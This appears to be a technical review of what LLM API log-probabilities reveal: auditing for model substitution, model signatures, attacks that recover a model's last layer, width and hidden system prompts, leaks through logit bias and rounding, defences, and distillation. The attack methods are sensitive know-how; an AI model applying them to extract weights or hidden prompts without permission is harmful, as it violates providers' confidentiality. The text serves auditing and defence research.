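A user could send the same prompt every day and check that the log-probabilities stay the same. But they vary even when the model doesn't change, because servers process several users' requests together and may run the next request on a different chip. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, therefore compare averages. Their method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the top-k log-probabilities. It repeats this *N* times in each of two periods, averages each token's log-probability, and calculates the average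 gap over all *n* tokens that appeared:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right|$$

Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of -0.50, -1.20 and -3.10 in the first period and -0.54, -1.12 and -3.40 in the second. The gaps are 0.04, 0.08 and 0.30, so their average, *S*, is 0.14. To check whether noise could explain this, the method pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates *S* for each split. If 3 of 1,000 random splits give an *S* of at least 0.14, the p-value is 0.003.

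To measure the method's sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting parameters or adding noise. They compared it with two methods that use only text:

| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
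| Benchmark monitoring | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | The wording of replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Its lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but it is far cheaper. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one round of sampling an hour, while each test in the experiment used ten samples from each version. With ten new samples an hour, log-probability tracking would cost about $1.40 a year.

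The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (models offered by particular providers) for over four months, comparing each day's replies with those of the day before. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of the 37 was probably superficial, since the spelling of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't. The researchers set a high threshold for reporting a change but had no way to confirm the results. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, and two didn't reply.

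The method can't distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware. A provider could also recognise the prompt and return stored log-probabilities. The biggest limitation is that only 164 of the 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

### Tracking changes from text alone

Chauvin and colleagues later developed a method called B3IT for APIs that return only text. It looks for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token. At a low temperature, a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

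If one of two leading tokens has a logit that is higher by *δ*, its probability at temperature *T*, ignoring all other tokens, is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}$$

Suppose the two tokens are tied and a small update raises one logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.25%, and the user would need about 160,000 samples for the difference to reach twice its standard error. At a temperature of 0.001, the probability rises to 99.995%, so a few samples are enough. If one token had been well ahead before the update, the model would have picked it at this temperature both before and after, and the samples would not have revealed the update.

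Rounding makes exact ties common, though they should otherwise almost never happen, and small variations in the computation then determine which token is chosen. To find border inputs, B3IT sends thousands of very short prompts three times each at a temperature of 0 and keeps those that don't always get the same first token. It takes 50 reference samples for each of five border inputs. Each later check takes three samples per input and measures how much the mix of tokens has changed.

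Using five inputs instead of one makes false alarms much less likely. If two tokens are exactly tied, the same token comes up three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for all five inputs is one in 1,024.

In tests on altered versions of nine open-weight models, B3IT achieved an AUROC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model equality testing scored 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT was nearly as accurate as log-probability tracking, and its cost is close to the $1.40 for tracking with ten new samples an hour. For detecting changes, log-probabilities therefore save little money compared with the best text-only method.

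B3IT also works on more services. The researchers tested 131 endpoints, all of them cheap, and found border inputs for 78%. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the user couldn't see the first token the model wrote. This could seriously limit its use on commercial reasoning models, which often hide their reasoning. In a separate run, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together's replacement of the Mistral model.

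### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested whether providers of Meta's open-weight Llama models were really serving the published weights. Their test takes about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both the API and a trusted copy. It then counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt match. If *x* and *x'* are replies from the trusted copy, *y* and *y'* are replies from the API, and *k* is the number of matches, the test calculates

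$$E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

If both sources serve the same model, the three averages are equal and the result is 0. Suppose instead that two replies match at 12 positions on average when both come from the trusted copy, at 14 when both come from the API, and at 11 when one comes from each. The result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11, or 4. Simulating the test on identical models shows how often chance would produce a value that large.

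In experiments with models that the researchers had quantised or watermarked, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers, and 11 (35%) differed from Meta's weights. Each set of prompts cost less than $1 per endpoint. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

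A failed test doesn't prove that the provider substituted a cheaper model, since a wrongly implemented temperature setting could also change the replies. Nor does a pass rule out compression. Together had disclosed that it used quantisation, and its endpoints passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, which the paper discloses.)

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined which substitutions different methods can detect:

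| Method | What it can detect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on replies | A different model, and often a different size of the same model | Quantised models, where it did no better than guessing |
| Asking the model who made it | A model from another developer | Smaller or quantised versions, and models told to give a false name |
| Model equality testing | Some quantised large models | Quantised small models, and services that substitute only 20% of replies |
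| Benchmark scores | A clearly weaker model | Quantised models, and providers that recognise the questions |
| Comparing log-probabilities with a trusted copy | Quantisation and minor version changes | Closed models, whose weights the user can't download |

Cai and colleagues consider log-probabilities the strongest of these methods. But their experiment measured only how much one model's log-probabilities vary between programs and chips, so it doesn't show how often the method would detect a substituted model. They also found that comparing text exactly is useless, because even at a temperature of 0, replies from commercial APIs never fully matched those from a local copy of the same model.

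A cooperative provider could offer much better evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware that issues a signed report of which program and weights it is running. The user then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. In a test by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, running the model this way reduced throughput by less than 3%.

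Users can check a reseller's copy of a closed model by comparing its replies with those from the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three unofficial resellers. At one of them, the replies sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test wouldn't certify a reseller, because the test covers only the questions asked.

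Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, made such audits cheaper by repeatedly asking a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the distribution of choices can be used to identify the model. The audit uses 250 requests across five questions, and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 on the four models they priced. The researchers report high detection rates across all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another.

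The audit combines the five p-values, giving the smallest the most influence. If one question has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined value is about 0.005 when the questions are weighted equally. Hidden instructions or changed settings can make a reseller fail even if it serves the right model. A reseller that recognises the questions could pass the audit by sending only those to the real model.

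### Signatures in the log-probabilities

All these tests need repeated samples, but a full vector of log-probabilities can identify a model from a single token position, because the last layer restricts which vectors the model can produce. The layer turns a hidden state of *d* numbers into a much longer list of logits, so the logits always lie in a *d*-dimensional subspace. For example, with two numbers in the hidden state and three tokens in the vocabulary, every list of logits would be a point on one plane. Each model has its own subspace, which serves as a linear signature.

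The linear signature is easy to forge, because anyone who collects about *d* full vectors from the API can work out the flat space they lie in and generate new vectors in it.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) uses a further restriction. Nearly all current models scale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates this sphere into an ellipse with *d* dimensions. A verifier who knows the ellipse can check a vector by reversing the stretching and seeing whether the result lies on the sphere. In tests on open-weight models, vectors were several orders of magnitude closer to their own model's ellipse than to those of other models, including a slightly earlier version of the same model.

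Forging this signature by the known route requires finding the ellipse, which has this many unknown parameters:

$$\frac{d(d+3)}{2}$$

For a hidden state of *d* = 4,096 numbers, the forger needs about 8.4 million full vectors. If the API returns only a few log-probabilities at a time, each vector takes on the order of *d* queries. The forger also runs out of short prompts and has to use longer ones, so the total cost grows as $d^3 \log d$. Doubling *d* makes the queries slightly more than eight times as expensive.

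Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the queries would cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's small babbage-002, $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and $16 million for a model the size of Llama 3 70B at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. Calculating the ellipse from the vectors then takes time proportional to $d^6$. The researchers extrapolate that this would take about 16,000 years on 64 processors for the Llama-sized model, but they timed the calculation only up to $d = 256$ and warn that the figure is rough.

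### What a signature would prove

Suppose a user sues over a harmful answer and the provider denies that its model wrote it. If the provider had already given the model's ellipse to a trusted third party, that party could check the user's saved log-probability vectors against it. A match would be strong evidence that each vector came from the model, but not that the vectors came from the same answer. A dishonest user could collect vectors from many harmless prompts and arrange them so that their most likely tokens spell out something harmful. To detect this, Finlayson and colleagues suggest checking the vectors against a record of everything the model has produced, or testing whether each vector fits the text that supposedly came before it.

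The third party could also forge vectors, because it knows the ellipse, and anyone could do so for an open-weight model. A vector that isn't on the ellipse doesn't prove that the provider switched models, since the user might have altered the numbers. The third party would have to query the API itself to confirm a switch. A list of 20 log-probabilities would be far too short for this check, because a hidden state with thousands of numbers can be adjusted to fit almost any 20 values.

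The resistance to forgery is also weaker than it first appears. In a follow-up, *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the earlier work showed only that the ellipse is hard to recover. Someone might still find a way to produce valid vectors without it.

The follow-up proposes a signature that needs only the order of the tokens from most to least likely. Each model can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. The researchers prove that finding a last layer that fits a given set of orders is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. But the proof doesn't rule out faster methods for typical models, and someone might be able to fake rankings without finding the layer. The signature also needs long lists of tokens. In a test of one ranking from Olmo 3 8B, ruling out the instruction-tuned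 version of the same model took the top 2,481 tokens, while OpenAI's chat API returns at most 20.

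## What log-probabilities reveal about a model's parameters and prompts

The linear signature that identifies a model comes from the model's last layer, so anyone who collects enough log-probabilities to determine the signature also learns most of what that layer contains. In 2024, two groups of researchers showed that this works on commercial models.

### Why the outputs reveal the last layer

Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and the last layer stores the weights. The length of the hidden state is the model's width. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two, so that its hidden state is just two numbers, *a* and *b*. The table gives the weights for each token and the logits for three prompts:

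| Token | Weights | Logit | Prompt 1 (*a* = 3, *b* = 1) | Prompt 2 (*a* = 1, *b* = 2) | Prompt 3 (*a* = 4, *b* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | *a* | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| dog | 0, 1 | *b* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| fish | 1, 1 | *a* + *b* | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| bird | 2, -1 | 2*a* − *b* | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| cow | -1, 2 | 2*b* − *a* | -1 | 3 | 2 |

The logits for the third prompt are the sum of the logits for the first two. Another prompt might give a different combination, such as twice the first list minus the second, but every list is a combination of the first two because two numbers determine all five logits. An outsider who sees only the logits can find the model's width by counting how many lists it takes before every new one is a combination of earlier ones. In this example it takes two, so the width is two.

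Real models work the same way. If *h* is the hidden state, *d* the width and *v* the number of tokens in the vocabulary, then

$$\ell = Wh, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{v \times d}, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(W) \le d$$

If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, its logits occupy only 4,096 of the 100,000 possible dimensions. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck. Log-probabilities reveal it just as well, because each list of them differs from the logits only by a constant, and subtracting the list's average removes that constant.

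The outputs also reveal the layer itself, though not completely. In the toy model, an outsider could use the logits for the first two prompts as the weights of a substitute layer. With suitable hidden states, the substitute would produce the same outputs as the real layer, so the outsider can't tell from the outputs which layer the model uses. The real layer differs from the substitute by an unknown mixing of its columns, which takes *d*² numbers to describe (four in the toy model). For a model like LLaMA 7B, with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the last layer has about 131 million weights, and describing the mixing takes about 17 million numbers.

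In practice, rounding errors keep the lists from being exact combinations of each other, but they are small enough to leave a sharp boundary. Carlini and colleagues tested six open-weight models and measured the width of five to within one dimension. The exception was GPT-2 Small, whose nominal width is 768 but whose measured width was 757. They checked the model's weights and found that it uses only 757 dimensions.

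### What researchers recovered from commercial models

Carlini and colleagues then tried the method on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. The API returned only the top five log-probabilities, so they used logit bias to get the rest.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
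| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage, for a total of $16, and later deleted the data. To check the result, they used the real layer to work out the missing mixing, which an attacker couldn't do. The recovered weights then differed from the real ones by about 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in the tests on open-weight models.

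Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same leak at the same time. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of log-probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the number of independent lists stopped growing between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the model's real width was 4,096, because errors in the data can only raise the count and developers traditionally choose powers of two. The guess is plausible, but babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which isn't a power of two.

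They also noted that most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, and inferred that GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used about as many for each token. But width is weak evidence of a model's size, because some models use only part of their parameters at a time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's total could be much larger.

Neither group obtained anything from the layers before the last one. In the toy model, an outsider learns how *a* and *b* become logits but not how the model calculates *a* and *b* from the prompt, and nearly all of the model's abilities lie in that calculation. The earlier layers include steps that aren't weighted sums, and Carlini and colleagues explain that even one such step breaks the method. Earlier attacks that recovered whole networks worked only on small ones of a simpler type. The last layer is also a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, for example,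 it holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total.

An attacker might also find the missing mixing if the provider stores each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, because just one mixing should then turn the recovered numbers into valid stored weights. Finding that mixing is NP-hard in general, although particular cases may be easier. The ellipse from the previous section would supply about half of the missing numbers, but Finlayson and colleagues consider extracting it from a large model practically infeasible with known methods.

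Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequence of learning the last layer. They published the work because it was the first time anyone had extracted precise parameters from a deployed language model, and because knowing the layer might make other attacks easier.

### Leaks that need no log-probabilities

Even without log-probabilities, users can extract a model's last layer if they can bias its logits. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the best method with log-probabilities took 0.25 queries per logit, and the best one without them took 3.7, about 15 times as many. The second method was less precise but still recovered each logit to about 18 bits. The researchers estimate that the attack costs about ten times as much overall without log-probabilities, so recovering babbage's last layer from text alone might have cost $120 to $180 instead of $12.

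The order of the tokens can also be used to approximate the last layer, given enough rankings, because tokens with similar weights tend to move up and down the ranking together. Finlayson and colleagues tested this in their work on rankings as signatures, using Pythia 70M, a small open-weight model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. When the rankings covered fewer than about 16,000 tokens, the last layer of a separately trained model resembled the real one more closely than the recovered layer did. A list of the top 20 tokens contains far too little information for this attack.

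Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, describe how rounding leaks a model's logits. A full list of log-probabilities would be the same for logits of 30 and 28 as for logits of 29.875 and 27.875, because both pairs are 2 apart. But computers store larger numbers less precisely, so adding the same bias can round differently in the two cases and change which token is chosen. This lets a user work out the original logits from the generated text alone.

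The method succeeded on all 128 inputs that Chen and Gong tried with a small Qwen model, in each of three common serving programs. It recovers only one missing number per prompt and reveals nothing more about the model's internals. The software can easily prevent the leak by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before it adds the bias. In their tests, this didn't change which tokens the model picked.

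### Numerical precision

Log-probabilities can also reveal how a provider runs its model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, found that 20 log-probabilities from a single call are enough to identify the number format of the logits. A format with fewer bits can store fewer values, so its logits fall on a coarser grid. The softmax step subtracts the same constant from every logit, which shifts them off the grid, so the method looks for a constant that shifts them all back onto it.

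One example in *precision extraction*, a longer account of the work, includes log-probabilities of -1.0124, -2.3718 and -3.7936. Adding about 3.1374 to each gives 17/8, 49/64 and -21/32, all of which the common 16-bit format BF16 can store exactly. With 20 values, they are extremely unlikely to all fit a grid coarser than the real one by chance.

The method indicated 32-bit logits for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and BF16 logits for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The researchers couldn't confirm these results independently. But the BF16 finding fits OpenAI's published examples, where values differ in steps of one eighth, which is the spacing between BF16 numbers from 16 to 32.

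*Precision extraction* describes the leak of the logits' format as relatively minor. That format doesn't show how the provider stores the rest of the model, and extra arithmetic on the logits before the softmax could hide it. The method might be more useful to a customer than to a competitor, because it could reveal that the provider had switched to a cheaper format without saying so.

### Recovering hidden prompts

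Many services put a hidden prompt before the user's message. It may contain personal information or instructions that the company considers valuable. The probabilities of the next token contain information about all the text before it, including this prompt. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao et al., 2023) showed this by replacing one word near the start of a text with a synonym. The probabilities still differed measurably many words later, especially for unlikely tokens.

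They then trained a second model, called an inverter, on about 2.3 million examples to reconstruct prompts from a full vector of next-token probabilities. It recovered 27% of unseen prompts exactly from Llama 2 7B and 23% from the chat version. Many of its other reconstructions were close. For a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize, it produced the same kind of question about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize.

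Morris and colleagues' inverter needed nearly the whole vector, and it reconstructed prompts poorly when given only the most likely tokens. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used the softmax bottleneck to reduce this requirement. In the toy model, two logits are enough to work out the other three. Likewise, about 4,600 log-probabilities should hold as much information about GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden state as all 100,277. Needing fewer log-probabilities at each position makes it practical to use many positions in the reply, which helps because details of a prompt often appear only after several tokens.

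Nazir and colleagues compared their method with the earlier one and with a method that reads only generated text. These are the shares of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each recovered exactly:

| Method | Prompts similar to the training data | Code prompts | Conversational prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text only | 21% | 17% | 1% |
| Probabilities at one position (Morris and colleagues) | 23% | 8% | 7% |
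| Log-probabilities at up to 64 positions (Nazir and colleagues) | 51% | 60% | 13% |

The large gain came from using probabilities from many positions. Probabilities from a single position were not clearly better than text, and they were worse for code prompts.

The gain was smaller on system messages, the standing instructions that companies most want to hide. Nazir and colleagues scored each reconstruction from 0 to 100 by how many tokens it shared with the original. Their method's reconstructions were still far from exact, scoring 38 and 34 on two collections of system messages, compared with 25 and 32 for the text-only method.

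An inverter also works best on the model it was trained for. When Nazir and colleagues applied one trained on Llama 2 7B to a Mistral model, it scored 38, while the text-only method scored 61. Training an inverter for GPT-3.5 Turbo on 2 million prompts, with 16 positions each, would require about 147 billion log-probabilities. An attacker could use less data, but would probably do better with generated text when targeting a commercial model.

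Token probabilities can also help people search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards.

### What the defences cost

Recovering the last layer or a hidden prompt takes log-probabilities for thousands of tokens at each position. Logit bias lets a user get these from an API that returns only a few, so removing it is the most direct defence. Anthropic never offered logit bias, and Carlini and colleagues say its models weren't vulnerable to their attack. Even without logit bias, one log-probability per token can allow a rough estimate of a model's width.

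Without logit bias, users can no longer ban words, steer the model towards a format or move a classifier's threshold directly. They can still estimate confidence, classify texts and calculate expected grades, since these need only the log-probabilities of generated text. Prompt log-probabilities are harder to offer safely because a user can supply any token, however unlikely, and learn its log-probability. This can leak the same information as logit bias.

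A provider could instead let users ban tokens but not adjust their logits, which Carlini and colleagues expected to stop their attack. Finlayson and colleagues later pointed out that users could still rank tokens by likelihood, by banning the most likely token to see which comes second, then banning that one, and so on. Even an approximate copy of the last layer would take thousands of queries per prompt this way, so allowing only bans is still much safer than full logit bias.

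OpenAI and Google limited requests that use logit bias and log-probabilities together, which makes the attack more expensive but not impossible. If the price rises tenfold, recovering the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost about $20,000, which a competitor could easily afford. Ordinary users lose little, mainly the ability to read the log-probability of a label that isn't among the most likely tokens. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta add that the protection weakens once anyone has recovered the layer and published it. For a model of width 4,096, recovering each further full vector of log-probabilities then takes about 4,096 values instead of 100,000.

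Noise is a limited defence if it changes with every request, because an attacker can average it out. For example, if an API adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each log-probability, a probability of 0.50 typically appears as 0.45 to 0.55. Averaging 100 requests reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so a determined attacker pays more but still succeeds. A company that ranks answers by confidence would hardly notice the noise, but someone who monitors a service for small changes would need many more samples. Noise fully blocks the inference of numerical precision, according to *precision extraction*. Carlini and colleagues ran only preliminary tests of noise and warn that it could make models less useful.

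Rounding log-probabilities to two decimal places would change each probability by at most about 0.5% of its value, which few users would notice. But it would probably do little to protect the last layer while logit bias is available. Carlini and colleagues recovered logits even from the winning token alone, which is the most extreme form of rounding. The steps of one eighth would also remain visible.

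Rate limits rely on an attacker needing at least as many logits per prompt as the model's width. For a width of 4,096 and five logits per request, that is about 820 biased requests for each prompt, far more than most users would send. But a limit based on the model's real width would reveal that width. The provider would also have to record everyone's requests and compare them across accounts, since an attacker could open many accounts, and this creates a privacy risk for all users. Software that looks for suspicious patterns avoids a fixed limit, but attackers have often evaded such software.

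Changing the model itself can remove the leak. Carlini and colleagues consider splitting the last layer in two, with a non-linear step in between. The first part's output would have to be wider than the vocabulary, so with 100,000 tokens the second part alone would need over 10 billion weights, compared with about 410 million in an ordinary last layer of width 4,096. Every reply would then take more computation. Models that read and write bytes instead of tokens have only 256 basic symbols, so a hidden state of thousands of numbers doesn't restrict their outputs, but a provider would have to train a new model.

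An easier way to disguise a model's width is to add false dimensions filled with random noise, which need not noticeably affect the replies. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. But it disguises only the width, because the larger space still contains the real one.

### The case for leaving the API open

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta argued in 2024 that providers didn't need to change their APIs. They wrote that knowing a model's width doesn't let a competitor fully reconstruct the last layer or improve its own model. People could already copy a model's behaviour or recover its prompts, and full log-probability vectors only make this cheaper. The vectors also let users audit the service. For example, if the log-probabilities change but the space they occupy doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or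 updated only part of the model.

The first argument still looks sound, since knowing the width hasn't let anyone recover a deeper layer. The second looks weaker because Nazir and colleagues, including Finlayson, have since more than doubled the rate of exact prompt recovery by making log-probabilities cheaper to collect. They now advise providers not to rely on the cost of queries to protect sensitive prompts. In auditing, text-only methods can detect many changes for a few dollars a year, though they can't show which part of the model changed.

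Their case is stronger for a service that returns only the top 20 log-probabilities at each position of generated text and doesn't accept logit biases. Such a service can leak the format of the logits and perhaps a rough estimate of the model's width, but the attacks on the last layer and on hidden prompts need far more than 20 values per position.

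## How much log-probabilities help someone copy a model's abilities

A competitor can copy a model's abilities without having its parameters by sending it many prompts, collecting the replies and training its own model on them. This is called distillation. The model that supplies the replies is the teacher, and the one trained on them is the student. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes distillation as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large model to a small one, and developers routinely use it on their own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines distillation as adversarial when someone does it systematically and without permission.

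### Hard and soft targets

A student that trains on text learns to predict the teacher's reply one token at a time. At each position, the token that the teacher wrote counts as the only right answer, which is called a hard target. If that token is *y*, and *p* stands for the student's probabilities, the loss is

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\ln p(y)$$

With the teacher's probabilities *t*, the student can instead learn to match the whole distribution, or soft target. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 only when the two distributions are equal:

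$$L_{\text{soft}} = \sum_v t(v) \ln \frac{t(v)}{p(v)}$$

Both losses push each token's logit up or down in proportion to the target minus the student's probability. Suppose a weather report could continue with three tokens, and the teacher happens to write "rain":

| Token | Teacher | Student | Push from the hard target | Push from the soft target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
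| snow | 0.30 | 0.10 | -0.10 | +0.20 |
| fog | 0.10 | 0.40 | -0.40 | -0.30 |

The student gives "snow" too low a probability, and the hard target lowers it further. The soft target raises it.

Over many samples, the hard targets average out to the same push as the soft target. The teacher writes "snow" 30% of the time, which pushes that token up by 0.90, and something else 70% of the time, which pushes it down by 0.10, for an average of +0.20. Text sampled at a temperature of 1 therefore contains the same information as the probabilities, but it is much noisier, so the student needs more text. No amount of text sampled at a temperature of 0 would reveal the 30% probability.

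Soft targets help most where the teacher model spreads probability across several tokens. If it gives one token a probability of 0.99, the soft target is almost the same as a hard target. Nearly every token in OpenAI's blue heart example was like this, and post-training tends to concentrate probability on one token even more.

Log-probabilities help a copier even less when the model's reasoning is hidden. The answer's log-probabilities depend on the one reasoning trace the model wrote, so a single token often has a probability close to 100%. The copier then learns little more from them than from the text itself.

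### What the top few probabilities are worth

*Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse a student model performs when it is trained on only part of the teacher's distribution. The researchers, who work at Samsung, wanted to train small models cheaply. Storing the full distributions for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary, so they looked for a way to store less.

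The obvious choice is to keep the *k* most likely tokens, but this biases the student. Suppose the teacher gives its top three tokens 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and divides the remaining 0.2 among thousands of others. A student trained only on the top three learns 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, with nothing left for the rest. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit $x_i$ shows why. If *K* is the set of tokens kept, then

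$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \Bigl(\sum_{j \in K} t_j\Bigr) p_i - t_i$$

For a token in the list, this is zero when the student's probability equals the teacher's divided by the list's total probability, which is 0.8 here. For any other token, $t_i$ counts as zero, so training keeps lowering the probability the student gives it.

The first experiment used a teacher model with 3 billion parameters to help train students with 300 million on web text. A student trained on the text alone had a loss of 2.81 (perplexity 16.6), and one that also had the teacher's full distribution reached 2.74 (perplexity 15.5). The table shows the cases between these two. Its last two columns show results with a simple correction that gives the missing probability to the token that actually came next in the text.

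| Tokens kept | Loss without correction | Loss with correction | Share of the full gain, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.96 | 2.78 | 44% |
| 20 | 2.83 | 2.76 | 73% |
| 50 | 2.80 | 2.76 | 83% |
| 100 | 2.77 | 2.75 | 97% |

OpenAI's chat API returns at most 20 values. Training a student on 20 values naively made it slightly worse than a student with no teacher, but the correction recovered nearly three quarters of the benefit. A provider can't assume that copiers will use the naive method. Even five values have some use. Anshumann and colleagues cite earlier work that trained students on five values and reduced the students' overconfidence by adjusting the temperature.

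Loss may also be the wrong measure for someone who wants a model's abilities. In a larger experiment, Llama 3 8B taught students with 3 billion parameters over 100 billion tokens:

| Target | Loss | Average test score | Score after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 2.37 | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| Top 12 | 2.50 | 56.6 | 57.7 |
| Top 50 | 2.40 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| 12 tokens chosen by sampling | 2.35 | 57.5 | 59.4 |
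| Full distribution | 2.34 | 57.5 | 58.4 |

The top-12 student predicted text worse than the student with no teacher but did better on the tests, especially after instruction tuning. When another model graded the students' written replies, the top-12 student scored lower, at 58.0 compared with 60.2. The value of a short uncorrected list therefore depends on which of these abilities the copier wants.

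Two differences suggest that log-probabilities would help someone copying a commercial chat model through an API less than they helped the students here. First, the "text alone" students learned from web pages, whereas a copier without log-probabilities would train on the teacher's replies, which already contain some of its knowledge. Second, neither teacher had gone through instruction tuning, so both probably had more spread-out probabilities than a commercial chat model.

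More training data can also replace some of the benefit of the teacher's distribution. When the researchers trained the small students on 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, the loss was 2.48 with or without the distribution. The test scores still differed, at 46.2 with it and 45.0 without it.

The fourth row of the table shows the method that Anshumann and colleagues recommend. It draws tokens at random from the teacher's distribution until it has about 12 different ones and weights each by how often it came up. Tokens outside the top 12 get the correct weight on average, so there is no systematic bias. With the small students, the direction of the training step differed by 4 degrees from the one the full distribution produces, compared with 58 degrees when using the top 12.

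In principle, someone with text-only access could collect the same data by asking repeatedly for the next token after the same opening. This would take at least one call for every token of training text, or 10 billion calls for the smaller experiment, so log-probabilities are hard to replace at this scale.

### Tokenizers, supplied text and recovered layers

A copier who uses log-probabilities also has to match the teacher's tokens to the student's. The teacher's tokenizer might split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", while the student's splits it into "unhapp" and "iness". The teacher's probability for "happiness" after "un" has no counterpart in the student, which never predicts a token at that point. Training on the teacher's text avoids this problem because the student's tokenizer can split the text again.

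In 2024, Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues proposed a training loss for teachers and students with different vocabularies, so a mismatch isn't an absolute barrier. A copier who knows the teacher's tokenizer could also train a new student that uses it, but then couldn't easily start from an existing open-weight model that uses a different tokenizer.

Distillation on web text, as in the Samsung experiments, requires prompt log-probabilities because the teacher has to score text it didn't write. It also works better when the teacher has been trained on similar text. With Llama 3 8B as the teacher, a small student's loss on a set of educational web pages improved only from 2.99 to 2.98. When the teacher was first fine-tuned on similar pages, the student's loss fell to 2.96. An API customer usually can't fine-tune the teacher this way and then get its probabilities, but could have the teacher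 write the training text instead.

Prompt log-probabilities would also allow on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a reply and the teacher scores each token of it. The student learns from its own mistakes, and it gets a score at every token instead of one mark for the whole reply. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, says this dense feedback makes training much more efficient. The loss is the reverse divergence, with the roles of student and teacher exchanged:

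$$L_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{t(v)}$$

Because the student samples the tokens itself, the difference between the two log-probabilities of each sampled token is an unbiased estimate of this sum. The copier therefore needs only one number per position from the API. An API that returns only that number for supplied text could be more useful to a copier than one that returns 20 alternatives for generated text.

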